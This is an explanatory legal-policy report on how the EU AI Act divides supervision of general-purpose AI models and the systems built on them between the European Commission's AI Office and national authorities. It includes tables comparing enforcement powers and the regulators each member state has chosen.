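# Which authority should supervise general-purpose AI models in the European Union

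## What is being supervised, and who does it now?

The European Union regulates artificial intelligence mainly through the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies directly in every member state. The Act distinguishes general-purpose AI models from AI systems. A general-purpose AI model can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many products, as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can. An AI system is the product that people use, such as a chatbot or a credit-scoring tool. Different authorities supervise the two. The European Commission supervises the companies that make the models, whereas in data protection and banking national authorities do much of the work.

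Article 88 of the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission exclusive powers to supervise and enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and requires it to entrust the work to its AI Office. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes the office as having "sole authority" over this part of the law. National regulators cannot open an AI Act case over how a company trained, tested or secured its model, but member states do choose who supervises most of the AI systems that companies build on those models. The question of which authority should supervise general-purpose models is therefore partly whether the Commission should keep a job it already holds alone, and partly how much the national choices still matter for the risks these models bring.

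The AI Office is a function within the European Commission, not a separate agency. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidated text of the Act, includes the definition that makes every reference to the AI Office a reference to the Commission. According to the European Commission's *Recital 162*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that open the Act, the legislature chose the Commission as supervisor to make the best use of centralised expertise and of synergies at Union level.

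The exclusivity covers only the AI Act's rules on models. The Act leaves data protection and consumer protection law in place, so a data protection authority that objects to the personal data in a training set can still pursue the company under data protection law.

### Models and systems

In its questions and answers on the Act, the European Commission quotes the legal definition of a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into a variety of downstream systems, however its maker markets it. An AI system is broader and more finished. It is a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.

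A company turns a model into a system by adding other components, such as a user interface, standing instructions, filters, or a connection to a customer database. Under the Act, a *provider* is a company that develops a model or a system and puts it on the market under its own name, and a *deployer* is an organisation that uses a system in its professional work. A bank that buys access to another company's model and builds a loan-assessment tool on it is the provider of the tool, while the other company remains the provider of the model.

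Some dangers come from the model itself. If a model can find and exploit flaws in software, every product built on it can too, unless the product's maker manages to block that ability. Other dangers arise only in a particular use. A model that writes plausible assessments of loan applicants harms none of them until a lender starts using those assessments to refuse loans. This difference is a sensible basis for the Act's division between models and products, but the division is less clear when one company makes both, as with the best-known chatbots.

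### What a model maker owes

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must keep up-to-date technical documentation of how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, and must give this to the AI Office or a national authority on request. It must tell companies that build on the model enough about its capabilities and limits for them to meet their own obligations. It must also adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content. Providers that openly release a model and its weights (the numerical values a model learns in training) under a free licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

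A *model with systemic risk* is a general-purpose model that carries extra duties because of its capability. The law presumes such capability once the computation used in training exceeds 10^25 operations, and the Commission can also designate models itself. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, as the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that publishes a guide to the Act, explains. Article 55 then requires the provider to:

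- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level;
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities;
- protect the model, and the physical infrastructure it runs on, against cyberattack.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) includes among the systemic risks chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, AI that escapes human control, harmful manipulation of people and damage to fundamental rights. *Frontier model* is a looser term for one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These are the models that currently raise concerns about cyber offence, help with weapons and loss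 of control.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but a provider that released a model before that date has until 2 August 2027 to bring it into line. They apply once the provider places a model on the EU market, including by selling its own product there with the model built in. Research and testing before that point lie outside the Act, but Article 55 requires providers to consider risks that may stem from a model's development. It is not obvious from the text how these two rules fit together for a powerful model that a company runs only inside its own laboratory.

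Most of the relevant companies have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to meet these duties. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Signing has a practical benefit, because the Commission has announced that it will concentrate on whether signatories follow the code.

### What the Commission can do about a model

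For the first year the AI Office could talk to providers but could not compel them. That changed on 2 August 2026.

Its mildest power, under Article 91, is to request documents and information. The request sets a deadline and warns of fines for misleading answers. After consulting the European Artificial Intelligence Board, on which the member states sit, the AI Office may evaluate a model itself if the documents do not settle whether the provider complies, or to investigate systemic risk. *Article 92* governs these evaluations and lets the Commission appoint independent experts and request access to the model through programming interfaces or to its source code.

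The extent of that access was unclear until July 2026, when the Commission adopted detailed rules. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows access to the model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it, at every level available to the provider's own employees. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators were doing. Otherwise, the provider might learn what they were looking for. The rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

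The Commission can next request measures under Article 93, which allows three kinds. It can ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54 (the latter covers the EU representative that most non-European providers must appoint). It can ask for risk mitigation, but only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. And it can ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Oddly, the first kind leaves out Article 55, so a request for better risk mitigation seems to need an evaluation first, which takes time and skilled people. In urgent cases the Commission can act faster under the July rules, which let it order interim measures, up to keeping a model off the market, on a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the law.

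Finally, the Commission can fine a provider if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Article 101 caps the fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

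The AI Office can learn of problems from others. Companies that build on a model can complain about its provider, and the Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts can issue a formal alert by majority vote. The office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. National authorities can also ask the Commission to act.

### The systems that moved to Brussels too

The Commission also supervises some AI systems, and the law on this has changed recently. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's page *Article 75 Mutual Assistance, Market Surveillance and Control of General-Purpose AI Systems* preserves the 2024 wording, which gave the AI Office powers to monitor and supervise a system's compliance if the same provider had developed both the model and the system. That wording did not make those powers exclusive or mention online platforms. It also did not mention corporate groups, so a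 company that trained a model in one subsidiary and sold the app through another could have argued that it fell outside the rule.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", rewrote the paragraph with effect from 27 July 2026. Under the new Article 75(1), the AI Office alone supervises two groups of systems:

- systems based on a general-purpose model where the same provider, or providers in the same corporate group, developed both the model and the system;
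- systems that are, or sit inside, a very large platform or search engine, meaning a service with more than 45 million monthly EU users that the Commission has designated under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services.

The first group has exceptions. National authorities still supervise systems related to products that EU product-safety law already covers, such as medical devices and machinery, and systems for critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. They also supervise certain systems that law enforcement authorities, border authorities and financial institutions provide, but this last exception is poorly drafted. It applies to all three kinds of body only "insofar as" their systems fall under Article 74(6), which concerns financial institutions alone. The reference is probably a mistake, since the recitals suggest that the legislature wanted to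 leave specialised supervision where it was, but a literal reader could say that the exception does not cover police or border systems.

As the provision is worded, none of the exceptions applies to the second group, so the AI Office supervises a system inside a very large platform even if it would otherwise fall into an excepted category. One example is Grok, the chatbot inside the social network X. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission opened an investigation into X under the DSA in January 2026, after manipulated sexual images appeared on the platform. Under the new paragraph, the Commission also enforces the AI Act for a chatbot in that position. The legislature wanted the two laws to work together, and made the platform's DSA risk assessment the starting point for examining such a system. But a recital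 lets officials use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees, which limits the benefit of having one institution enforce both.

The exclusive power covers deployers only when they belong to the provider's own group. Other deployers, such as an employer that uses a chatbot for its staff, answer to a national authority for that use, whoever made the chatbot.

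The AI Office has different powers over these systems than over models, and the differences do not always match the size of the risk.

| | Over a model | Over a system in its exclusive remit |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Request for documents and information, with fines for failing to comply | Simple request, or a binding decision; order to preserve data |
| Inspection | Access to the model for evaluation, up to the level employees have | Remote or on-site inspection; officials may enter premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms |
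| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, for intentional or negligent breaches | 7% or €35 million for prohibited practices; 3% or €15 million for most other breaches |
| Daily penalties | Article 101 mentions them but sets no rate | Up to 5% of average daily income or turnover |

A company can face a larger fine for a chatbot that manipulates its users in a prohibited way than for releasing a model without assessing loss-of-control risk. Withdrawing a frontier model would cost its maker far more than either fine.

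### The national bodies

A **market surveillance authority** is a national body that checks AI systems on the market. It can demand documents and data and, as a last resort, the source code of a high-risk system. It can order corrections, withdrawal or recall, and member states' laws provide for fines. A country usually has several of these authorities, because the AI Act generally assigns certain kinds of system to existing specialist regulators.

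The **single point of contact** is the one market surveillance authority in each member state through which the AI Office and other states communicate with that state. National authorities use it to ask the AI Office to look into a system that only the AI Office may supervise. The contact point represents its country in Brussels, but the role does not by itself give it any power over models.

The **Digital Services Coordinator** is a role under the Digital Services Act (DSA), not the AI Act. The coordinator leads enforcement of the DSA in its member state, mostly over online services established there, while the Commission directly supervises the very large services. Some countries have given this role and AI Act work to the same authority.

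### Three products

Anthropic develops both the Claude model and the Claude app. The AI Office supervises the model under Article 88 and the app under the first group in Article 75(1). It therefore also enforces the rule, in force since August 2026, that a chatbot must tell people they are dealing with a machine. If the Commission designated such a service as a very large search engine, it would fall into the second group too. If a telephone company built a customer-service bot on the same model, a national market surveillance authority would supervise the bot, because the telephone company would be its provider but did not develop the model. This would be so even though a customer might not be able to tell the two products apart.

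When a bank builds a credit tool on an unrelated firm's model, and the tool is not part of a very large platform, a national authority supervises the tool and the AI Office supervises the model. Credit scoring of individuals is a high-risk use, and under the European Commission's *Article 74* the default authority for a bank's high-risk system is the one that already supervises the bank's finances, though a member state may choose another. If the bank thinks the model maker has withheld information it needs, it can use the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). If the bank's own group had trained the model, the national supervisor would still oversee the tool, under the exception for financial institutions.

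The high-risk rules for such tools start on 2 December 2027. Until then, the bank's supervisor enforces only the AI Act's bans on certain practices and a few of its transparency duties, in addition to all the usual financial law.

When a medical device contains an AI model developed by the device maker's own group, the national authority that checks medical devices supervises the system, unless the member state has designated another. The AI Office would otherwise supervise it because one group developed both the model and the system, but the first exception applies because medical devices fall under EU product-safety law. A model that only detects fractures in X-rays is not general-purpose, so the rules on model providers do not apply to it. If the group adapted a broad model that can also draft letters, summarise records and write code, the AI Office supervises that model while the national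 authority supervises the device. High-risk duties for the device begin on 2 August 2028, three years after the duties on new general-purpose models.

### Mandate, technical staff and enforcement culture

Two authorities with the same legal powers can use them very differently. Three criteria help to compare the bodies that member states have chosen with each other and with the AI Office.

An authority's *mandate* is the tasks and powers the law gives it and the interests it must protect. When supervising a chatbot, a data protection authority focuses on personal data, while a telecoms regulator is more likely to focus on the service and its market. Neither has a statutory duty to ask whether the model could help someone attack a power grid. The AI Office does, through the duties in Article 55 that it enforces.

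*Technical staff* means people who can examine a model or system and judge its maker's claims about it. Total headcount is a poor guide to technical capacity, since an authority with hundreds of lawyers and inspectors may have nobody who can design a test of a model's hacking ability. The 2026 amending regulation requires that the AI Office receive adequate resources, and a recital calls for enough permanent staff with in-depth technical expertise. It gives no number and leaves the matter to the ordinary budget procedure.

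*Enforcement culture* means an authority's settled habits, including whether it waits for complaints or starts cases itself, whether it negotiates or orders, how quickly it moves and how often it fines. The AI Office has been fairly open about preferring dialogue. The European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with providers "a first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* quotes an official who similarly described a "constructive dialogue" with the companies. Both statements describe intentions at the time the powers began, so they are weaker evidence of the AI Office's habits than the cases it goes on to bring.

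## What can a national authority still do about a frontier model?

A national authority cannot use the AI Act to make a company test, secure or withdraw a frontier model, because only the Commission enforces those duties. It can supervise the products that other companies build on the model, and it can press the AI Office to act. Under other laws, such as data protection or criminal law, national bodies can act directly against the model maker. By December 2026 they had used some of those laws against chatbot makers, but most of their options under the AI Act had no publicly known use.

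### Products that other companies build

When a recruitment company rents access to a frontier model and uses it to build a tool that ranks job applicants, the national market surveillance authority supervises the tool. If corrections fail, the authority can take the tool off the market.

A national authority's job gets harder if the fault lies in the model. A recruitment company's tool may mark down applicants with foreign-sounding names, and the company may not know why. The authority can ask the model maker for its technical documentation under Article 53 of the AI Act, but cannot fine it for refusing, since only the Commission enforces that duty.

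Under Article 75(3), as set out in the European Commission's *Article 75*, a national authority may send the AI Office a reasoned request if it cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model. It must first have made "all appropriate efforts" to get the information itself. The AI Office then enforces access and has at most 30 days to pass on whatever it considers relevant to the system's compliance. Article 75(3) gives the authority no right to test the model.

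The route is also of little use yet, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules for those start in December 2027 at the earliest. An authority investigating a product today under the Act's bans or transparency rules has to use one of the more general requests described below.

Taking the recruitment tool off the market would protect applicants but leave the model available to every other product. That is reasonable when the harm is biased hiring. It does little about a model that helps attackers break into networks, because they do not need the recruitment tool.

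### Requests to the AI Office

A national authority can ask for information under Article 75(3). It also has three ways to ask the AI Office to use its own powers. The AI Office has a stronger duty to reply to some of these four requests than to others.

| What the authority wants | Legal basis | When the AI Office must answer |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the model behind another company's high-risk system | Article 75(3) | Within 30 days |
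| Action on a system that only the AI Office supervises, by formal request | Article 75(2a) | Within four months |
| The same, by informal request | Article 75a(2) | No deadline |
| Use of the Commission's powers over a model | Article 88(2) | No deadline |

Article 75(2a), added by the 2026 amending regulation, lets a national authority formally ask the AI Office to use its powers. The authority needs "well-founded and sufficient reasons" to suspect an infringement, and it must send the request through its country's single point of contact. The request has to name the provider or deployer, describe the facts, identify the provisions at issue, explain the suspicion and any harm, and say which authority is asking. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of it. Within four months, the Office must tell the contact point either that it intends to use its powers or why it will not. If it goes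 ahead, it must report major developments and the outcome, but it has no deadline for finishing the case.

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a* sets out an informal way for a national authority to alert the AI Office. The authority needs only "reason to suspect" a breach. The provision does not mention the contact point or specify what the alert must contain, so the authority can raise an alarm quickly, but the AI Office does not have to reply.

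A request under Article 88(2) is the most relevant one for frontier risks. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 88*, market surveillance authorities may ask the Commission to use its powers over models where this is "necessary and proportionate" to help them with their own tasks under the Act. Those tasks mostly concern systems, so an authority worried that a model could help someone attack a power grid would probably have to connect that worry to a product it supervises. The request is also one of the weakest, because the Commission has no deadline and no duty to give reasons.

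### Working for the AI Office

The AI Office needs help from national authorities to enforce the rules on AI systems. Under Article 75a(5), it can ask a market surveillance authority to carry out an inspection or other fact-finding in its own country on the AI Office's behalf, using the authority's powers under national law. That paragraph says the authority "may" do this, but Article 75(1b) obliges national authorities to give the AI Office the assistance it needs, so a flat refusal would be hard to defend. If a company obstructs the AI Office's own inspectors, the national authority must help them, with the police if necessary. A national judge may have to authorise the inspection and can check that the coercive measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, but cannot review whether the inspection is necessary.

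Article 75a(7) lets the AI Office appoint experts, auditors and whole investigative teams from national authorities if those authorities agree. This is probably the best way for a well-staffed national authority to influence a case, because its people would see the evidence. But information collected under Article 75a may be used only for the AI Act's purposes, so a data protection authority that lent investigators could not simply reuse their findings in a data protection case.

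The AI Office must also tell the authority responsible for a national market before it restricts, withdraws or recalls a system there. The authority has no veto, and Article 93, which covers the withdrawal of a model, does not require this notice. For most high-risk systems, the provider reports a serious incident to the authority where it happened. But for systems under the AI Office, the provider reports to the AI Office, which must pass the information on to the country where the provider or its legal representative is based, so the country most affected may not be told.

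### The AI Board and the scientific panel

Each member state has one representative on the European Artificial Intelligence Board. The AI Office attends without voting, under the Board's first rules of procedure (European Commission, 2024). According to the consolidated text from Osborne Clarke, the Board gives the Commission opinions, including on the scientific panel's formal alerts about models, and collects member states' views on those alerts. The Board cannot open or close a case or impose a fine. It has more influence on general matters because the Commission must take "utmost account" of its opinion when assessing whether a code of practice is adequate.

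The scientific panel could be more useful to an authority without specialists of its own. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) lets a market surveillance authority ask for the panel's help with its work under the AI Act. The AI Office decides within two weeks whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking the panel's workload into account, and must give reasons if it refuses. If it agrees, the Commission appoints one expert to lead the work and two to contribute. The member state may have to pay the experts' fees.

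The panel's experts can help an authority examine a system it supervises. An authority cannot make the panel issue an alert about a model, but it could send the panel evidence and hope that a majority of the members agree to issue one.

### Access for fundamental-rights bodies

Article 77 applies to bodies that enforce EU law protecting fundamental rights. The law firm CMS counts 208 of them in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*. Digital Austria's *Artificial Intelligence*, an Austrian government page, lists data protection, equal treatment, child protection and media supervision among their fields.

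The 2026 amendments changed how national bodies that protect fundamental rights get documents. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 77* prints the old and new wording together. Previously, these bodies could request any documentation that the Act required for certain high-risk systems, and only had to inform the market surveillance authority. Now they ask that authority for the documents, which it must obtain from the company if necessary, and the new wording is not limited to high-risk systems. If the documents do not settle the matter, the bodies can still ask the authority to organise a technical test, but only of a high-risk system.

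For a model maker's own chatbot, the body would presumably send its request to the AI Office, which has the powers of a market surveillance authority over such products. Documentation about the model itself seems to fall outside Article 77, because the Commission does not supervise models as a market surveillance authority. A body that needs to go further may still question companies directly under other EU or national law, as a recital in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms.

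### Other laws

A data protection authority can order a company to delete personal data or stop processing it in a particular way, and can fine the company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. In a cross-border case, the authority of the country where the company has its main EU establishment normally leads, so the authority that first finds a problem may not be the one that decides the case.

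A consumer protection authority can order a company to stop misleading advertising, manipulative sales practices or unfair contract terms, and can usually seek or impose a fine. It could act against a false claim that a chatbot is safe for children, but it would struggle to act against a dangerous ability that the company described honestly.

Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a national Digital Services Coordinator can order an online service established in its country to stop breaking the law, and can fine it up to 6% of worldwide turnover. For very large services, the Commission enforces the main duties instead. ChatGPT joined that group on 31 August 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026). *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) points out that the designation covers ChatGPT's information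 retrieval but not its conversational functions. A national coordinator probably cannot do much about the rest, because the DSA applies to services that carry, store or search other people's content.

**Cybersecurity.** Under the NIS2 Directive, the EU's law on the security of important networks, national authorities can order companies in listed sectors to undergo audits and fix weaknesses. Those sectors include cloud computing and data centres but not AI models as such. An authority may therefore have more power over a company that an AI agent breaks into than over the company that trained the agent.

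Under criminal law, police and prosecutors can search premises and seize evidence, and courts can punish individuals and, in many countries, companies. Evidence held abroad usually takes much longer to obtain.

Article 2 of the Act leaves member states' powers over national security untouched (Eduverse, *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*). A government could use its own law to ban a chatbot from ministry computers or keep a supplier out of sensitive networks. Its power to block a model for everyone in the country is much less certain, because the Court of Justice can review whether such a measure is proportionate.

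### A worked example

Suppose in mid-December 2026 a market surveillance authority learns that a model maker's chatbot turns ordinary photographs of real people into realistic nude images. Since 2 December the Act has banned marketing a system that does this without the person's consent, if the result is foreseeable and reproducible and the company lacks adequate safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the full wording. Because the same company developed the model and the chatbot, only the AI Office can enforce the ban against it.

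On day one, the authority can test the chatbot as any customer could, using photographs of consenting staff, and record the instructions and results. It can collect complaints, send the AI Office an informal request, and alert the police and the data protection authority. If an unrelated local company sells a photo app built on the same model, the authority can immediately open a case against that company. The authority cannot use the AI Act to demand documents from the model maker or order it to change the chatbot.

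The authority then sends the formal request to the AI Office in Brussels through the single point of contact. The request should name the authority and the company, cite the new ban in Article 5, describe what happened to the people in the images, and explain why the authority suspects a violation. The authority cannot see the company's internal safeguards, so its best evidence is a repeatable test showing that the chatbot complies with ordinary requests. If the AI Office receives the request on 15 December 2026, it must reply by 15 April 2027.

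If the AI Office takes the case, it can use its powers over AI systems, including the power to fine, or it can close the case by making the company's own commitments binding. It might ask the same national authority to carry out an inspection.

If the AI Office declines, the contact point gets the reasons. The Act provides no appeal and does not return the case to the authority. The authority can send another request with better evidence, or raise the matter in the Board's sub-group for market surveillance authorities. The national government could sue the Commission in the Court of Justice, but this looks hard to win, because the AI Office may choose whether to use its powers. Using other laws is more practical and does not require the AI Office's permission. Prosecutors could pursue people who make or share the images, and a data protection authority could try to stop the company from processing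 the photographs.

### What national authorities have used so far

No national authority is publicly known to have sent the AI Office a formal request under Article 75(2a). This is weak evidence that none has, since neither side has to publish requests. The rule took effect only on 27 July 2026, and the AI Office would have had until 27 November to answer even a request received that day.

The publicly known enforcement work has come from Brussels. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to model makers on 24 August 2026. The Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). It asked both companies where in the EU the incidents had effects, according to Uuk's *The EU AI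 Act Newsletter #115* (2026). National authorities could presumably help answer that, but Uuk mentions no role for them in the inquiry. At the Board's meeting on 18 November, member states exchanged experiences of market surveillance and prohibited practices.

In the autumn of 2026, the Commission still had only a draft of its detailed rules for cases about AI systems. According to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026), each of six investigative steps would restart the five-year limit on fines, up to ten years in total. That would give the AI Office time for a slow case but do little to help a national authority waiting for it to act.

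The formal request seems adequate when a chatbot fails to tell people it is a machine, because a few months' delay does limited harm. It is too slow when a model's agents are breaking into company networks. In that case the authority would do better to phone the AI Office and send the formal request later, while the national cybersecurity agency helps the companies under attack.

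## Which authorities did member states choose under the two laws?

Most member states gave the new work to bodies they already had. The usual choice under the Digital Services Act (DSA) was the telecoms regulator. It is also the most common choice to lead on the AI Act, although in the summer of 2026 half of those choices were still proposals and six states had chosen nobody. None of these bodies supervises general-purpose models, but the AI Act authorities supervise the products that other companies build on those models.

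### The 27 choices

The DSA columns below come from the European Commission's *Digital Services Coordinators*, dated March 2025. The AI Act columns come from a tracker that the Future of Life Institute updated on 17 June 2026, except for the entry on Germany, whose law took effect in July. The table does not include any bills that other parliaments passed later in the year.

The "lead authority" is the single point of contact, or the body a government has proposed or announced for that role. "Settled" means the state has designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves the organisations that assess certain high-risk systems before sale. "Pending" covers bills, announcements and partial designations.

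| State | Digital Services Coordinator | Type | Lead AI Act authority | Type | AI Act status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | KommAustria | Communications and media | None | – | None |
| Belgium | BIPT | Telecoms | None (BIPT expected) | – | None |
| Bulgaria | Communications Regulation Commission | Telecoms | None | – | None |
| Croatia | HAKOM | Telecoms | None | – | None |
| Cyprus | Radiotelevision Authority | Media | Commissioner of Communications | Telecoms | Settled |
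| Czech Republic | Telecommunication Office | Telecoms | Same body | Telecoms | Pending |
| Denmark | Agency for Digital Government | Digital government | Same body | Digital government | Settled, with gaps |
| Estonia | Consumer Protection and Technical Regulatory Authority | Consumer | None | – | None |
| Finland | Traficom | Telecoms | Same body | Telecoms | Settled |
| France | Arcom | Media | Directorate-General for Competition, Consumer Affairs and Fraud Control | Consumer and competition | Pending |
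| Germany | Bundesnetzagentur | Telecoms | Same body | Telecoms | Settled |
| Greece | Telecommunications and Post Commission | Telecoms | None | – | None |
| Hungary | National Media and Infocommunications Authority | Communications and media | Minister for Enterprise Development | Ministry | Settled |
| Ireland | Coimisiún na Meán | Media | Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment | Ministry | Settled, interim lead |
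| Italy | AGCOM | Communications and media | National Cybersecurity Agency | Cybersecurity | Settled |
| Latvia | Consumer Rights Protection Centre | Consumer | Same body | Consumer | Pending |
| Lithuania | Communications Regulatory Authority | Telecoms | Same body | Telecoms | Settled |
| Luxembourg | Competition Authority | Competition | National Commission for Data Protection | Data protection | Pending |
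| Malta | Malta Communications Authority | Telecoms | Malta Digital Innovation Authority | Digital agency | Settled |
| Netherlands | Authority for Consumers and Markets | Consumer and competition | Inspectorate for Digital Infrastructure | Telecoms | Pending |
| Poland | None in March 2025 | – | Commission on Development and Safety of AI | New AI agency | Pending |
| Portugal | ANACOM | Telecoms | Same body | Telecoms | Pending |
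| Romania | ANCOM | Telecoms | Same body | Telecoms | Pending |
| Slovakia | Council for Media Services | Media | Office for Digital Integrity | Digital agency | Pending |
| Slovenia | AKOS | Telecoms | Same body | Telecoms | Settled |
| Spain | National Commission for Markets and Competition | Competition | Spanish AI Supervisory Agency | AI agency | Pending |
| Sweden | Post and Telecom Authority | Telecoms | Same body | Telecoms | Pending |

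The June tracker listed 9 member states as settled, 12 as partly settled and 6 as having no authority. Germany's law moves it from partly settled to settled, which changes the totals to 10, 11 and 6.

| Type of body | DSA coordinators | AI Act leads, chosen or proposed | AI Act leads, settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecoms | 13 | 10 | 5 |
| Communications and media | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Media only | 4 | 0 | 0 |
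| Consumer or competition | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| AI or digital agency | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Digital government agency | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ministry | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Data protection | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cybersecurity | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| None | 1 | 6 | – |

Some of these labels are debatable. An early count found 17 telecoms regulators among the coordinators, probably including Poland's and the three bodies that combine communications and media. The consumer and competition authorities of Spain, Estonia and the Netherlands also help regulate network industries, so they know more about telecoms than their label suggests. The Dutch inspectorate counts as a telecoms body here because it supervises networks and radio equipment.

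Other counts of the AI Act choices differ because they measure different things. In April, the regulatory research firm Cullen International (2026) found that nine of 19 states had given their telecoms regulators enforcement powers, including Ireland and Luxembourg, where another body leads. In June, its *Status of national AI laws across Europe* (2026) found national AI laws in force in only four of 21 states: Denmark, Finland, Italy and Slovenia. Hungary and Ireland had already designated their authorities, but by decree and statutory instrument respectively.

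### One body or two

Ten states have given, or plan to give, the same body the lead under both laws: the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Latvia, Lithuania, Portugal, Romania, Slovenia and Sweden. Ten others split the roles: Cyprus, France, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Spain. The remaining seven have a gap under one law or the other.

States were much more likely to give their coordinator the AI Act lead if it was a telecoms regulator than if it was a pure media regulator. Of the nine states that have a telecoms regulator as coordinator and have picked an AI Act lead, all but Malta picked the same regulator. None of the four states with a pure media regulator as coordinator gave it the AI Act lead.

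The AI Act partly explains this, because it borrows the idea of a market surveillance authority from EU product law, under which officials check goods on sale and order unsafe ones off the market. That work is closer to what a telecoms regulator does with radio equipment than to what a media regulator does with broadcasts.

A Digital Services Coordinator can still work on AI when a member state splits the roles between two bodies. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, is both the country's Digital Services Coordinator and one of its market surveillance authorities. For the best-known chatbots, the choice between one body and two matters less because the Commission handles most of the work under both laws.

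### One authority or fifteen

Cyprus has the simplest arrangement. Its Commissioner of Communications is the market surveillance authority, the notifying authority and the single point of contact. Finland divided AI Act powers among authorities that already supervised particular sectors, including the Energy Authority and the Medicines Agency. Traficom, the transport and communications agency, is the single point of contact.

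Ireland designated 15 existing bodies. Euronews (2025) lists the central bank, the Data Protection Commission, the consumer and competition authority and the Health and Safety Authority among them. The enterprise minister is the contact point until a National AI Office takes over, which the government planned for August 2026. The Dutch draft law would divide the work among ten authorities, with the data protection authority and the infrastructure inspectorate jointly coordinating them.

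Germany is somewhere in between. Its network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), is now the market surveillance authority, contact point and complaints office, but product-safety authorities and the financial regulator, BaFin, keep their own sectors. Under the law (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), BaFin also checks AI systems directly connected with financial services at banks that the European Central Bank supervises.

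*Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025) measured how much member states' choices differed just before the AI Act's deadline for designating authorities. Pinto collected laws, drafts and announcements from public sources between February and July 2025, often using machine translation, and found published plans for 14 states. Each plan named between one and 13 market surveillance authorities, and half named three or fewer. States divided the notifying role much less, with nine of the 14 naming only one authority for it.

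These figures show what states were considering rather than what they did. The Bulgarian plan came from a minor party, and the German one from an unofficial draft written before the 2025 election. Pinto also left out product-safety authorities that gained powers without being named in a plan, so the real numbers are probably higher. France's plan, which came too late to be counted, proposed 17 authorities, some of which cover the same area.

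If a hospital in Cyprus complains about a tool that another company built on a frontier model, one office can take the complaint, investigate the tool and write to the AI Office. In Finland, the Medicines Agency might understand the hospital better, but it would need Traficom to pass on a formal request. Knowledge of a sector is an advantage when the harm depends on how people use a product, but it is less useful for dangers that are not specific to one sector, such as a model's hacking ability.

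### Why governments chose as they did

The AI Act leaves states wide discretion, and most governments relied on existing regulators, as the Act does for some systems. Only five of the 14 states in Pinto's sample (Germany, Ireland, Luxembourg, Poland and Spain) gave work to a new body or to one taking on its first duties of this kind. The new German body is a unit inside the Bundesnetzagentur. Only Poland and Spain planned a separate AI agency as both market surveillance authority and contact point. Pinto explains that an existing authority can draw on its experience, while a new one loses time recruiting but can organise itself around AI from the start.

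Cost was probably another reason to choose existing regulators. The Act requires states to give their authorities adequate money, staff and infrastructure, and an existing regulator already has lawyers, inspectors and an office. This is an inference from the requirement, and governments may have had other reasons.

Member states had a recent precedent in the DSA, which required them to name coordinators by February 2024, almost 18 months before the AI Act deadline. Many had therefore only recently decided which regulator should handle digital services. Of the 20 states that had both a coordinator and an AI Act lead, ten chose the same authority for both roles. Some of them might have chosen their telecoms regulator even without that precedent.

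Rivalry between authorities also mattered, and it is better documented. According to press reports that Pinto cites, France's designation dragged on for months because it was difficult to divide powers between authorities. The eventual plan divided the work among most of the competing authorities, with a directorate of the economy ministry coordinating them.

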